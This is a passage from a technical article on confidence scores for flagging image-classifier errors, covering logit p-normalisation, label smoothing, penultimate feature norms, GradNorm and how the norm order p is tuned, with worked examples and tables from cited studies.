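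Cattelan and Silva also tested the method on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and on Oxford Pets, a set of photographs of 37 cat and dog breeds. They report that the results confirmed their main findings, so the method's success isn't limited to classifiers with 1,000 classes. Both data sets still have far more classes than the two or three at which the formula works poorly.

### Label smoothing as the deciding factor

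Xia and colleagues tested the method independently and found that it helps networks trained with label smoothing but does little for others. They trained the networks themselves and varied only the amount of smoothing, which Cattelan and Silva could not do with their collection of ready-made networks. They avoided mixup because it also changes the labels. They trained a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer on ImageNet, and a segmentation network, which assigns a class to every pixel, on street scenes from the Cityscapes data set.

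With MSP as the score, smoothing made errors harder to detect in all three, and more smoothing made them harder still. Among the most confident 10% of predictions on a mixture of ImageNet photographs and sketches, about 9,100 in all, 168 were wrong without smoothing. Spreading 10% of the target probability over all classes raised that number to 470, and spreading 30% raised it to 905. If the user allowed only a 1% error rate on ordinary ImageNet images, the smoothed networks could classify almost none of them.

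MaxLogit-pNorm removed most of this damage. In one street scene, the network trained with label smoothing had labelled part of a pavement as road with very high confidence, and normalisation made its confidence in that error much lower. For networks trained without smoothing, normalisation barely changed the risk-coverage curves. Xia and colleagues strongly recommend the method for networks trained with label smoothing.

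Many of the networks on which MSP did badly in earlier surveys were trained with label smoothing. The technique is so common on ImageNet that papers sometimes don't mention it, so a user may not know whether a downloaded network was trained with it. In that case, comparing the scores on labelled images is a safer way to choose between them.

### Why normalisation can undo the damage

Xia and colleagues explain both effects through the gradient, which determines how training changes each logit. Compared with ordinary training, smoothing adds a downward push on the top logit in proportion to

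s × (probability that the prediction is correct − 1/K)

where s is the share of the target probability that smoothing spreads over the K classes. With s = 0.1 and 1,000 classes, the push is 0.095 for a prediction that is 95% likely to be correct and 0.040 for one that is 40% likely. Smoothing therefore lowers the top logits of good predictions more than those of bad ones.

This describes only one force on the logits during training and doesn't prove where they will end up, so the researchers also checked trained networks. In the smoothed ResNet-50, wrong predictions had higher top logits on average than correct predictions with the same MSP. In the network without smoothing, the two groups had about the same top logits. The top logit therefore added information about errors beyond MSP only in the smoothed network.

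The last step of the explanation is less secure. Xia and colleagues prove that if all logits are positive, adding the same positive number to each lowers the normalised max logit without changing the softmax outputs. They conclude that normalisation lowers the score of predictions with high top logits. But centring removes any number added to all the logits, so the proof doesn't apply to the centred method, which both they and Cattelan and Silva use. They report that centring made little difference in their experiments because the mean logit was already close to zero. In that case, two predictions with identical softmax outputs must also have nearly identical logits, so the effect described in the proof would be small.

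A better explanation is that predictions can have the same MSP for different reasons. The earlier label smoothing example compared a photograph that certainly shows a cat with one that has a 10% chance of showing a lynx. Small errors in 999 low logits reduced the MSP of the certain photograph to 0.802, just below the 0.810 of the doubtful one. The top logit is 8.3 above the mean for the certain photograph and 9.0 for the doubtful one. The prediction that is more likely to be wrong therefore has the higher top logit at about the same MSP, which matches what Xia and colleagues measured.

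With p = 2, MaxLogit-pNorm gives the certain photograph 0.9995 and the doubtful one 0.80, which restores the right order. In the doubtful photograph, the lynx logit is about three-quarters as large as the cat logit after centring, so it lowers the score considerably. The certain photograph's other 999 logits are all close to the mean, so they barely lower its score. The logit margin also ranks this pair correctly, which is consistent with the two methods having similar average gains on ImageNet.

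### Normalising during training

Normalising logits during training changes the network itself and has a different purpose, which is to reduce overconfidence. *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (2022) introduced this approach, called LogitNorm. According to the paper's analysis, the growth of logits during training is a likely cause of overconfidence.

LogitNorm divides the logits by their 2-norm and by a fixed constant before calculating the loss. Scaling up all the logits by the same factor then no longer reduces the loss, so the network can improve only by changing the logits relative to one another. LogitNorm requires retraining the network, which may change its predictions. MaxLogit-pNorm works on an already trained network without changing its predictions, and it allows norm orders other than 2. The user can also return to MSP at any time.

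LogitNorm's success is not evidence that normalising the logits after training helps to flag errors. A later version, in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025), made several scores, including MSP, better at detecting unfamiliar images, especially those very different from the training data. But its main tests covered OOD detection, calibration and accuracy, none of which shows whether a network's correct predictions score higher than its mistakes.

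## What the p-norm of the penultimate features measures

Logit p-normalisation removes the overall size of the logits, whereas a feature norm score keeps the size of the penultimate features and ignores their direction, which largely determines the predicted class. For the cat picture, with features (3, 0, 1), the 1-norm is 4 and the 2-norm is 3.16, and as p grows the norm approaches the largest feature, 3. It isn't obvious why a larger norm should be associated with correct predictions, since the calculation doesn't use the class weights.

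### Length and angle

The 2-norm appears directly in the formula for a logit:

logit = ‖h‖ × ‖w‖ × cos θ + b

Here h is the feature vector, w is the class's weight vector, θ is the angle between them, and b is the class's bias, a constant. For the cat picture, with both biases zero, the cat logit is 3.16 × 1.41 × 0.89 = 4 and the dog logit is 3.16 × 1.22 × 0.52 = 2.

Without biases, the feature norm is a common factor in all of a picture's logits, so it affects the size of the top class's lead but not which class comes first. Doubling the cat picture's features would raise its MSP from 0.844 to 0.980, just as halving the temperature for that picture would. A feature norm score can therefore work if the network tends to produce longer feature vectors for the pictures it classifies correctly.

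### Why training rewards longer features

The usual training loss, cross-entropy, gives one reason to expect this. For the cat picture the loss is −ln 0.844 = 0.17, and doubling the features would cut it to 0.02. If the picture's label were "dog", doubling the features would raise the loss from 2.17 to 4.02. Lengthening the features always lowers the loss when the right class has the highest logit, but eventually raises it when a wrong class does.

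Yu, Shin and colleagues (2022) make a simpler version of this argument in *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection*. Cross-entropy pushes the probability of the right class towards 1 on every training image, which requires large logits and therefore feature and weight vectors with large norms.

Park, Chai and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, object that this explanation isn't general. When they trained a network with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, its features became shorter overall during training, but familiar images still had clearly longer features than unfamiliar ones. This rules out growth in the average norm as the explanation, but the loss can still favour longer features on easy images than on hard ones while weight decay shrinks them all.

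The training argument also applies only to training images. Once a network classifies almost all of them correctly, few errors remain from which it could learn to produce features with a small norm when its prediction is wrong. The loss does not directly control the norm on new images.

### Why unfamiliar images often have shorter features

The usual explanation for why unfamiliar images have small features is that training tunes the network's filters to patterns in the training images, and a picture with few of those patterns activates the filters weakly. A blurred or partly hidden cat could also activate them weakly, so small features might also be a sign of classification errors.

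Yu and colleagues found exceptions in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Unfamiliar images often activated the last block of layers strongly, and the block before it separated familiar from unfamiliar images better. Photographs of house numbers, which are visually simple, produced small norms in every block except the last.

Their method therefore chooses which block to use. It cuts training images into nine squares, shuffles them, and picks the block whose norm drops most as a result. This norm is an average over the channels of a feature map, not a p-norm of the penultimate features. On the ResNet-18, Yu and colleagues recalculated MSP with the chosen block's norm in place of the last block's, which raised the average AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images from 0.919 to 0.947. In that network, the size of the final features was making MSP worse at this task.

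The order of layers within a block also mattered. Batch normalisation rescales activations using statistics from the training data. Yu and colleagues placed it before each convolution instead of after, which raised the average AUROC of their own score from 0.944 to 0.959. The norm therefore depends on design choices that have little to do with whether an image is familiar.

### The hidden-classifier account

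Park and colleagues offer a different explanation, in which the 1-norm of the features is the top logit of a second classifier hidden inside the network. To construct that classifier, they replace each positive weight in the last layer with 1 and every other weight with −1. (They also extend the construction to earlier layers.)

In the cat picture, the cat weights (1, 0, 1) become (1, −1, 1). Multiplying them by the features (3, 0, 1) gives a hidden logit of 3 − 0 + 1 = 4, which is exactly the 1-norm. The two match because no active feature has a negative sign for "cat". In general, when no feature is negative,

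1-norm − hidden logit = 2 × (total of the features whose sign is −1 for that class)

Park and colleagues prove that the gap between the norm and the hidden logit disappears if training aligns the pattern of active features with the signs of the correct class's weights. In a five-layer network they trained on CIFAR-10, the pattern and the signs matched more closely as training went on, the gap shrank, and the hidden classifier became more accurate.

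However, this account explains why unfamiliar images have smaller norms only if the hidden classifier is less confident about them. Park and colleagues take this assumption from earlier theory about classifiers, which holds only under certain conditions. The theorem therefore links the norm to a kind of confidence but does not show whether that confidence is reliable.

The 1-norm also doesn't reflect ties between classes. In the cat picture, the dog weights (0.5, 1, 0.5) become (1, 1, 1), so the hidden logit for "dog" is also 4. Cat and dog are tied, yet the hidden classifier's top logit is as high as these features allow. At best, then, the 1-norm resembles a max logit, which ignores how close the second-highest logit is and never clearly beat MSP on the 84 classifiers that Cattelan and Silva tested.

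Park and colleagues also tested whether the norm depends on what the classes mean. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with several kinds of label, including random ones. Even with random labels, the norm separated the training images from unfamiliar images. It failed only when every image had the same label. The norm also separated new CIFAR-10 images from unfamiliar ones, but only when the images in each class had something in common.

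A network trained on random labels cannot learn to predict the class of a new image, yet its feature norm still carries information about which images it has seen. The norm can therefore measure how familiar an image is without measuring whether the classifier's answer is right. That is useful for detecting unfamiliar images without class labels, but it is a reason for caution when using the norm to detect errors.

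### Inactive features

The 1-norm also doesn't measure how many features are inactive. The vectors (4, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) both have a 1-norm of 4, but the first has three inactive features and the second has none. Park and colleagues found that familiar images left more features inactive than unfamiliar ones did. Their negative-aware norm (NAN) divides the 1-norm by the number of active features, which gives 4 for the first vector and 1 for the second.

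The division made a very large difference on ImageNet. The table gives average AUROCs for detecting unfamiliar images. The ImageNet network is a ResNet-50 trained with a contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together and pushes images of different classes apart.

| Network | MSP | 1-norm | NAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.907 | 0.924 | 0.949 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.869 | 0.580 | 0.923 |

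The plain 1-norm beat MSP on CIFAR-10 but was only slightly better than chance on ImageNet. That ImageNet result may not apply to other values of p, because higher norm orders also favour concentrated features. For example, the 2-norm of (4, 0, 0, 0) is 4, while that of (1, 1, 1, 1) is 2.

### A small norm limits the margin

Whatever makes features long or short, there is a strict mathematical link between their norm and the logit margin. The lead of class i over class j is

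logit of i − logit of j = sum over the features of (w_i − w_j) × h + (b_i − b_j)

where each term of the sum uses one feature and its two weights. Set the biases aside. No term can exceed the size of its feature times the largest weight difference, so the whole sum can't exceed the 1-norm of the features times that largest difference. Hölder's inequality extends this to every norm order from 1 upwards:

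margin ≤ ‖h‖_p × ‖w_i − w_j‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

Here i is the predicted class and j is the runner-up. The q-norm is called the dual of the p-norm. For p = 2 the dual is also the 2-norm, and for p = 1 it is the largest absolute value in the vector. In the cat picture, the margin over "dog" is 2, and its upper limit is 3.16 × 1.22 = 3.87 with p = 2 and 4 × 1 = 4 with p = 1.

A small feature norm therefore forces a small margin. It also limits MSP, because it limits the difference between the top logit and every other logit. In the small network, if a picture is classified as a cat and its features have a 2-norm of 0.5, neither of the other two logits can be more than 0.71 below the cat logit, so MSP can't exceed about 0.50. Biases weaken this guarantee, since a class with a large bias can have the highest logit even when all the features are zero.

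A large norm guarantees nothing. Take a network with two classes, weights of (1, 0) and (0, 1), and no biases.

| Features | 1-norm | 2-norm | Max logit | Largest cosine | Logit margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) | 10 | 7.1 | 5 | 0.71 | 0 |
| (3, 0) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

The norm reflects the total amount of evidence, including conflicting evidence. The features (5, 5) have a larger norm than (3, 0), even though they leave the two classes exactly tied. Changing p doesn't help, because the norm of (5, 5) is always at least 5 and the norm of (3, 0) is always 3. A photograph of a cat and a dog could produce features like (5, 5), with strong evidence for both classes, while a small, distant cat could produce (3, 0).

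The 2-norm of the features is their distance from the origin. Without biases, all logits are zero at the origin, so every class ties there, but other points on the decision boundary may be much closer to the features. The cat picture's features are 3.16 from the origin but only 1.63 from the boundary where "cat" and "dog" tie. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* also treats distance to the origin and distance to the decision boundary as separate quantities.

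A ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 has 512 penultimate features but only ten classes, so the gaps between its logits depend on at most nine directions in feature space. Changes along the remaining directions, at least 503 of them, can alter the norm without altering any gap. The norm can therefore contain information that is absent from the margin and the maximum softmax probability, but that information may not be related to errors.

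### ReLU and layer normalisation

What the norm measures also depends on the operations just before the last layer. Many convolutional networks use ReLU there, which replaces negative values with zero. The 1-norm is then the sum of the activations, which equals the logit of an extra class with a weight of 1 on every feature and no bias. Without ReLU, features can be negative, and a negative feature raises the norm as much as a positive one of the same magnitude, even if it lowers the predicted class's logit.

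Many transformers use layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of each input's features and divides by their standard deviation. The squares of the normalised features then add up to the number of features. With 768 features, as in ViT-B/16, their 2-norm is √768 ≈ 27.7 for every image, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, so it can't be used to rank images.

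Other norm orders still vary. Each of the vectors below has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Features after layer normalisation | 1-norm | 2-norm | 4-norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | 4 | 2 | 1.41 |
| (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) | 3.46 | 2 | 1.75 |

An evenly spread feature vector has a larger 1-norm and a smaller 4-norm than a concentrated vector with the same 2-norm. When the 2-norm is fixed, the 1-norm and 4-norm therefore measure how the features are distributed rather than their overall size, and they can rank images in opposite orders. If correct predictions tend to have concentrated features, a larger 4-norm would suggest more confidence, but a larger 1-norm would suggest less.

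Layer normalisation usually also multiplies each feature by a learned number and then adds a second learned number. The 2-norm then varies between images, because some features are scaled more than others. Some transformers, such as Swin, normalise the features of each image patch and then average over the patches. This also makes the norm vary, since the average of several equally long vectors is shorter when they point in different directions.

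### Feature norms across vision transformers

How much the norm varies depends heavily on training. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) compared four transformers with the same ViT-B/16 design. In three of them, feature norms varied strongly both between classes and within each class. The fourth was trained with augreg, a tuned combination of image alterations and regularisation, and its norms varied little. One of the three with strongly varying norms started from the same pretrained network as the augreg model but was fine-tuned differently.

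Differences in feature norm between classes are a problem for a norm score with a single threshold. If photographs of one breed of dog typically have larger feature norms than photographs of another, the threshold will flag more photographs of the second breed as likely errors, even when the network is equally accurate on both.

Müller and Hein also dispute the idea that unfamiliar images have smaller norms. They compared ImageNet photographs with those in NINCO, a collection checked to make sure it contains no ImageNet classes. The NINCO photographs often had larger norms, in networks with and without extra pretraining. Noise and other artificial images tended to have smaller norms. Müller and Hein suggest that the opposite pattern that Park and colleagues found comes mostly from simple networks trained for a very long time.

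Müller and Hein mainly studied a different detector, based on the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features are from the nearest class average, adjusted for how much features normally vary in each direction. For most networks, this detector rated images with longer feature vectors as less familiar, the opposite of the pattern a feature norm score is based on. In one test on a Swin transformer, they halved the feature vectors of all the NINCO images, and the detector then accepted all of them as familiar.

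Dividing each feature vector by its 2-norm before measuring the distance improved detection on 41 of 44 ImageNet networks. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the average share of unfamiliar images accepted fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (2024) reports a similar benefit for a detector that estimates how common a feature vector is. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, normalising the features strongly improved detection of images very different from those in CIFAR-10.

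These results mean that the norm's relation to familiarity can be weak or reversed, and that a user can't infer the direction from the network's design. They concern other detectors, so they don't prove that the norm is useless as a score.

### Splitting the max logit into cosine and norm

In 2023, Zhang and Xiang, in *Decoupling MaxLogit for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, used the length-and-angle formula to test how much each part contributes to the max logit. If biases are negligible and all the class weights have about the same length, the max logit ranks images by

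feature norm × largest cosine

They used each factor as a score by itself. In the earlier two-class example, the largest cosine and the margin both rank (3, 0) above (5, 5), but (5, 5) has a large enough norm that its max logit is higher.

On a WideResNet trained normally on CIFAR-100, the cosine had an average AUROC of 0.818 over six collections of unfamiliar images, while the norm had 0.569. The max logit, which multiplies the two, had 0.810, so including the norm slightly lowered the AUROC.

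Zhang and Xiang conclude that the norm limits the max logit's performance. The loss is small, though, and the norm was still of some use. Adding the two scores, with a weight chosen using random noise as the unfamiliar images, gave 0.823.

Later experiments changed how the network was trained. One used a cosine classifier, which removes the feature norm from the logits, so each logit is a fixed constant times the cosine. Others used focal loss, which puts more weight on difficult images, or centre loss, which pulls each image's features towards the average for its class.

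| Last layer | Training loss | Max logit | Cosine | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Cross-entropy | 0.810 | 0.818 | 0.569 |
| Ordinary | With focal loss | 0.802 | 0.815 | 0.439 |
| Ordinary | With centre loss | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.649 |
| Cosine classifier | Cross-entropy | 0.825 | 0.841 | 0.764 |
| Cosine classifier | With focal loss | 0.834 | 0.909 | 0.699 |
| Cosine classifier | With centre loss | 0.896 | 0.774 | 0.899 |

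The norm's score depends on how the network was trained. It ranges from 0.439, which is worse than chance, to 0.899, which is close to the table's best result of 0.909 from the cosine with focal loss. When the network is trained with both a cosine classifier and centre loss, the norm scores higher than the cosine from the same network.

With a cosine classifier, the length of the features can't change the loss, yet the norm became much better at detecting unfamiliar images. This is hard to reconcile with the argument that the norm works because training rewards longer features. LogitNorm, which removes the overall size of the logits from the loss, seems to have a similar effect. According to *T2FNorm* (2024), it increases the ratio between the feature norms of familiar and unfamiliar images compared with ordinary training. A more plausible explanation in these networks is that unfamiliar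 patterns activate the filters more weakly.

Zhang and Xiang suggest that an ordinary last layer lets a network reduce its loss by lengthening the features of easy images while neglecting hard ones. Feature norms then vary widely among familiar images, and the norms of hard images overlap with those of unfamiliar images. A cosine classifier prevents the network from reducing its loss this way, and they found that it made the features within each class much more compact.

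The same variation might help with error detection. An OOD detector raises a false alarm if it flags a hard photograph of a known class, but the classifier is more likely to get that photograph wrong. A norm that is low for hard images could therefore be bad at detecting unfamiliar classes and still help to flag errors. Zhang and Xiang tested only unfamiliar images, so their finding that the norm makes the max logit less effective may not apply to errors on familiar ones.

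## How the norm order is chosen

Zhang and Xiang measured features by their 2-norm, while Park and colleagues used the 1-norm. Changing the norm order p can reverse the ranking of two inputs. For example, here are the norms of two feature vectors at several values of p.

| p | Norm of (3, 0, 0, 0) | Norm of (1, 1, 1, 1) | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 16 | second |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | second |
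| 1.26 | 3 | 3 | tied |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | first |
| 4 | 3 | 1.41 | first |
| ∞ | 3 | 1 | first |

The first vector has only one active feature, so its norm is 3 at every p. The second has a norm of 4^(1/p), which equals 3 when p = ln 4 / ln 3, or about 1.26.

The formula raises each feature to the power p before adding them up, so a larger p gives strong features more weight. Suppose an image activates one feature at 10 and 1,000 others at 0.1. The strong feature supplies about 1% of the sum with p = 0.5, 9% with p = 1, 91% with p = 2 and 99.999% with p = 4. As p goes to infinity, the norm becomes the size of the largest feature. As p falls towards 0, the sum approaches a count of the active features, however weak they are.

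Below p = 1, the formula no longer gives a true norm, because the sum of two vectors can be larger than their sizes combined. With p = 0.5, (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have size 1, but their sum (1, 1) has size 4. This doesn't matter for a confidence score, which only has to rank inputs.

If two feature vectors differ only in scale, every p ranks them the same way. The choice of p affects the ranking when one input has a few strong features and the other has many weak ones.

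Logit p-normalisation divides by the norm, so a larger p reduces how much distant classes lower the score. At p = ∞, the divisor is the largest centred logit in absolute value. When this is the top logit, as it usually is, the score is exactly 1 and can't rank predictions.

### Tuning p on labelled data

No formula gives the best p for a particular network, so one has to try several values:

1. Take labelled examples that the classifier hasn't trained on, and split them into a tuning set and a test set.
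2. Run the classifier on them once, keeping the logits or features and noting which predictions are right.
3. For each p on a grid, calculate the scores on the tuning set and their AURC or AUROC.
4. Keep the p with the best result, but go back to MSP if it does about as well on the same examples.
5. Measure the chosen score on the test set.

Trying another p takes almost no time, since it only needs the stored numbers. Cattelan and Silva advise tuning p with the same metric used for evaluation, because the p that gives the best AURC may not give the best AUROC. They use a grid search because AURC changes in jumps, when two predictions swap places in the ranking, so gradient methods don't work.

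The test set has to be separate because the best of several measurements is usually partly due to luck. Suppose ten values of p all have a true AUROC of 0.85, and each measurement has a standard error of 0.02, roughly what 500 images with 100 errors would give. If the ten measurements were independent, the highest would average about 0.88, which is 0.03 above the true value. But neighbouring values of p rank the images in nearly the same order, so their measurements rise and fall together and the inflation is smaller. Plain MSP has no setting to choose and gets no such boost, so tuning p on the test set makes the comparison unfair to MSP.

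### Which p works for logits

Cattelan and Silva tried whole-number values of p from 0 to 10 and saw no need to go higher, because the norm quickly approaches its limit as p grows. The table shows the average positive gain in NAURC over MSP on their 84 ImageNet classifiers, first with the same p for every classifier and then with p tuned for each one on 5,000 images.

| p | MaxLogit-pNorm | Normalised MSP |
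|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.058 |
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.060 |
| 2 | 0.015 | 0.065 |
| 3 | 0.051 | 0.067 |
| 4 | 0.064 | 0.068 |
| 5 | 0.068 | 0.068 |
| 6 | 0.068 | 0.068 |
| 7 | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| 8 | 0.065 | 0.067 |
| 9 | 0.064 | 0.067 |
| Tuned | 0.069 | 0.068 |

The familiar choice of p = 2, which LogitNorm uses in training, gives MaxLogit-pNorm less than a quarter of the gain it gets from a tuned p. With 1,000 classes, hundreds of small logits can still contribute more to the norm at p = 2 than one logit close to the maximum. Normalised MSP is much less sensitive to p because it also has a tuned temperature, and lowering the temperature also reduces the influence of classes with logits far below the maximum.

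The paper describes its 0-norm as the sum of all nonzero values, but centred logits always add up to zero. The results in the p = 0 row fit a count of the nonzero values instead. On ImageNet that count is almost always 1,000, so dividing by it does not affect the ranking. Normalised MSP then reduces to MSP with a tuned temperature, and both have the same gain of 0.058. MaxLogit-pNorm reduces to the top logit minus the mean logit, which is also how the full version of LogitGap ranks inputs. That ranking never clearly beat MSP on the 84 classifiers.

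Cattelan and Silva tuned p separately for each classifier. For MaxLogit-pNorm, the chosen value was usually 5 or 6, but it was 4 for two large vision transformers, ViT-L/16 and ViT-L/32, and 8 for two of the DenseNets. The choice of 8 may be mostly noise, since normalisation had little effect on those networks. It improved the NAURC of DenseNet-161 from 0.191 to 0.187 and left that of DenseNet-201 at about 0.189.

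Tuning p adds very little over fixing it at 5 or 6. With 5,000 tuning images, the gain was 0.0686 with tuned p, compared with 0.0681 with p fixed at 6. With 1,000 tuning images, the tuned gain was 0.0680, about the same as with p fixed at 6.

Choosing p = 6 from this table means choosing it on test images. This is unlikely to inflate the gain much, because the same value had to work for 84 classifiers, each tested on 45,000 images. But p = 6 may not suit a classifier with far fewer classes, which has fewer small logits to suppress, so a lower p might work as well or better.

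With a fixed p, a user still needs labelled data to check whether normalising beats MSP on their network.

### How much data tuning needs

Tuning p for MaxLogit-pNorm takes fewer than 500 labelled images to get close to the best result on ImageNet, or less than one image for every two classes. On CIFAR-100 it takes fewer than 100, or less than one per class. Cattelan and Silva estimated this with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and a VGG19 on CIFAR-100. They tuned p on subsets of different sizes, repeated this for 50 random splits, and compared the results with those from choosing p directly on the test images. Tuning on the test set is legitimate here because it is used only to show the best result tuning could reach.

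Across all 84 ImageNet classifiers, reducing the tuning set from 5,000 images to 500 lowered the average positive gain of MaxLogit-pNorm only from 0.0686 to 0.0672. For normalised MSP, the gain fell from 0.0680 to 0.0584, and the results varied much more between splits.

The difference comes from the number of settings tried. MaxLogit-pNorm has about ten candidate values of p, and those from 4 to 8 perform so similarly that picking the wrong one makes little difference. Normalised MSP also needs a temperature for every p, and the temperature grid had 300 values. With so many combinations, a small tuning set is more likely to favour one that did well by chance. Adding a second setting to MaxLogit-pNorm had the same drawback. When Cattelan and Silva also tuned a constant to add to the centred logits, the gain stayed at 0.0687 with 5,000 tuning images but fell from 0.0680 to 0.0674 with 1,000.

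These image counts depend on how often the classifier is wrong. The ResNet-50 is about 81% accurate, so it makes around 95 errors on 500 images. A classifier that is 99% accurate would make about five, which is far too few to compare norm orders.

### GradNorm's comparison of norm orders

The most detailed comparison of norm orders for features comes from OOD detection. *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (Huang, Geng and Li, 2021) introduced a score called GradNorm. It is based on the KL divergence between equal probabilities for all classes and the network's softmax output. This divergence measures how different the two distributions are, and GradNorm is the 1-norm of its gradient with respect to the last layer's weights.

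The score doesn't require an actual gradient calculation. At a temperature of 1, the gradient for the weight connecting a feature to a class is

feature × (probability of the class − 1/K)

where K is the number of classes. Adding up the absolute values over all features and classes gives

GradNorm = (1-norm of the features) × (sum over the classes of |probability − 1/K|)

The cat picture has features (3, 0, 1), with a 1-norm of 4, and softmax probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The probabilities differ from 1/3 by 0.51, 0.22 and 0.29, which add up to 1.02. The score is therefore 4 × 1.02 = 4.08. The first factor is a feature norm score, and the second measures how uneven the softmax output is.

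In the ImageNet tests, multiplying the 1-norm of the features by the output factor detected unfamiliar images better than either factor alone. On a ResNetv2-101, the product had an average AUROC of 0.863, compared with 0.817 for the output factor and 0.747 for the 1-norm, which was below the 0.793 of MSP.

Huang and colleagues also varied the norm order. The table shows some of their results on four collections of unfamiliar images. iNaturalist contains plants and animals, SUN and Places contain scenes, and Textures contains surfaces and patterns.

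| Score | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradNorm, p = 0.3 | 0.835 | 0.867 | 0.815 | 0.828 | 0.836 |
| GradNorm, p = 0.8 | 0.827 | 0.848 | 0.798 | 0.921 | 0.848 |
| GradNorm, p = 1 | 0.903 | 0.890 | 0.848 | 0.811 | 0.863 |
| GradNorm, p = 2 | 0.877 | 0.803 | 0.778 | 0.702 | 0.790 |
| GradNorm, p = 4 | 0.847 | 0.767 | 0.746 | 0.667 | 0.757 |
| GradNorm, p = ∞ | 0.832 | 0.748 | 0.730 | 0.661 | 0.743 |
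| MSP | 0.876 | 0.783 | 0.768 | 0.745 | 0.793 |

GradNorm has its best average with the 1-norm, where it beats MSP. With p = 2, its average is slightly lower than that of MSP. Huang and colleagues suggest that the 1-norm works best because it uses all parts of the gradient equally, while higher orders emphasise the largest ones.

The best order varies by collection, however. Raising p from 0.8 to 1 lowered the AUROC from 0.921 to 0.811 on Textures but raised it from 0.827 to 0.903 on iNaturalist. These changes are surprisingly large for such a small step, and the paper doesn't explain them.

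The comparison used the same four collections as the paper's main results, so the test data influenced the choice of p = 1. But GradNorm with p = 1 also had a higher average AUROC than the paper's other methods on a DenseNet-121 and on networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, so its success can't be due only to choosing p with the test data.

A bigger difficulty in choosing a feature norm is that p changes both factors of the gradient norm. The p-norm of the gradient is the p-norm of the features times the p-norm of the differences between the probabilities and 1/K. At p = ∞, the feature factor is the largest feature and the output factor is, for any reasonably confident prediction, MSP minus 1/K. The fall in AUROC from p = 1 to p = ∞ could therefore come from the features, the output or both. Separating the two effects would require changing p for the features while keeping the output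 factor fixed, but Huang and colleagues report the feature norm alone only for p = 1.

The 1-norm's advantage was also inconsistent in smaller tests. Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?*, compared several gradient scores on networks trained on handwritten digits, house numbers or CIFAR-10, using the other two collections as unfamiliar images. When they averaged the size of the last layer's gradient equally over all possible labels, the squared 2-norm had an AUROC of 0.887 and the 1-norm 0.850. When they weighted the labels by the network's own probabilities, the 1-norm was slightly ahead, at 0.925 to 0.919. Results varied across the six pairings of data sets by much more than these differences between norms.

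Igoe and colleagues also found that GradNorm's output factor alone did better than the full score, with an average AUROC of 0.935 compared with 0.906. Multiplying by the feature norm made detection worse on these networks, the opposite of what happened on ImageNet. They conclude that this kind of score doesn't need gradients, since the features and the softmax output contain everything it uses.

### Why later work uses 1 or 2

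Researchers have mostly used the 1-norm or 2-norm of the features. Park and colleagues chose the 1-norm because their hidden-classifier argument applies only to p = 1. In *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, Xia and Bouganis (2022) took the 1-norm from GradNorm and combined it with softmax confidence to form a score.

Yu and colleagues combine two norm orders. They take the 2-norm of the positive activations within each channel of a feature map, then average over the channels, which amounts to a 1-norm across them. Their method selects which block of the network to use but keeps the norm orders fixed. *Out-of-distribution detection based on subspace projection of high-dimensional features* (2024) uses the 2-norm of the features from a fully connected layer because a norm is easy to compute.

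All of these choices were at least partly for detecting unfamiliar images. No published study appears to have tuned the order of a feature norm to detect classifier errors.

### An order chosen for OOD detection may not suit errors

The best p for detecting unfamiliar images can be bad for flagging errors. Suppose a classifier correctly labels a familiar image with features (3, 0, 0, 0). It mislabels another familiar image, with features (2, 2, 0, 0), because that image contains evidence for two classes. An unfamiliar image has features (2.5, 0, 0, 0).

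| Image | 1-norm | 4-norm |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar, classified correctly | 3 | 3 |
| Familiar, classified wrongly | 4 | 2.38 |
| Unfamiliar | 2.5 | 2.5 |

With p = 1, both familiar images score above the unfamiliar one, so OOD detection is perfect, but the wrong prediction scores above the correct one. With p = 4, the correct prediction scores highest, as error detection requires, but the unfamiliar image scores above one familiar image. Tuning would therefore select p = 1 for OOD detection and p = 4 for error detection.

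Real features may not follow this pattern, but anyone with labelled data can check by tuning p for a feature norm as they would for MaxLogit-pNorm. The good results for logits with p = 5 or 6 don't suggest a starting point for features, because a large p suppresses distant classes in the logits, not weak features. A sensible grid would include 1, 2, some larger values and perhaps a few below 1. An AUROC clearly below 0.5 would also be informative, because it would mean that wrong predictions tend to have larger norms on that network.

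## Feature norms tested on classifier errors, alone and combined with softmax

Used alone, the 1-norm of the penultimate features hardly separates a classifier's right answers from its wrong ones. Xia and Bouganis measured this on convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, and averaged the results over five training runs per network. The table gives the AUROC on ordinary test images from the same 200 classes.

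| Network | MSP | 1-norm | GradNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.904 | 0.481 | 0.602 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.903 | 0.369 | 0.502 |

At a threshold that accepts 95% of correct predictions, MSP also accepts 52% of wrong ones on both the ResNet and the DenseNet. The 1-norm accepts 95% of wrong predictions on the ResNet and 99% on the DenseNet. On a third network, MobileNetV2, the 1-norm has an AUROC of 0.536, slightly better than chance.

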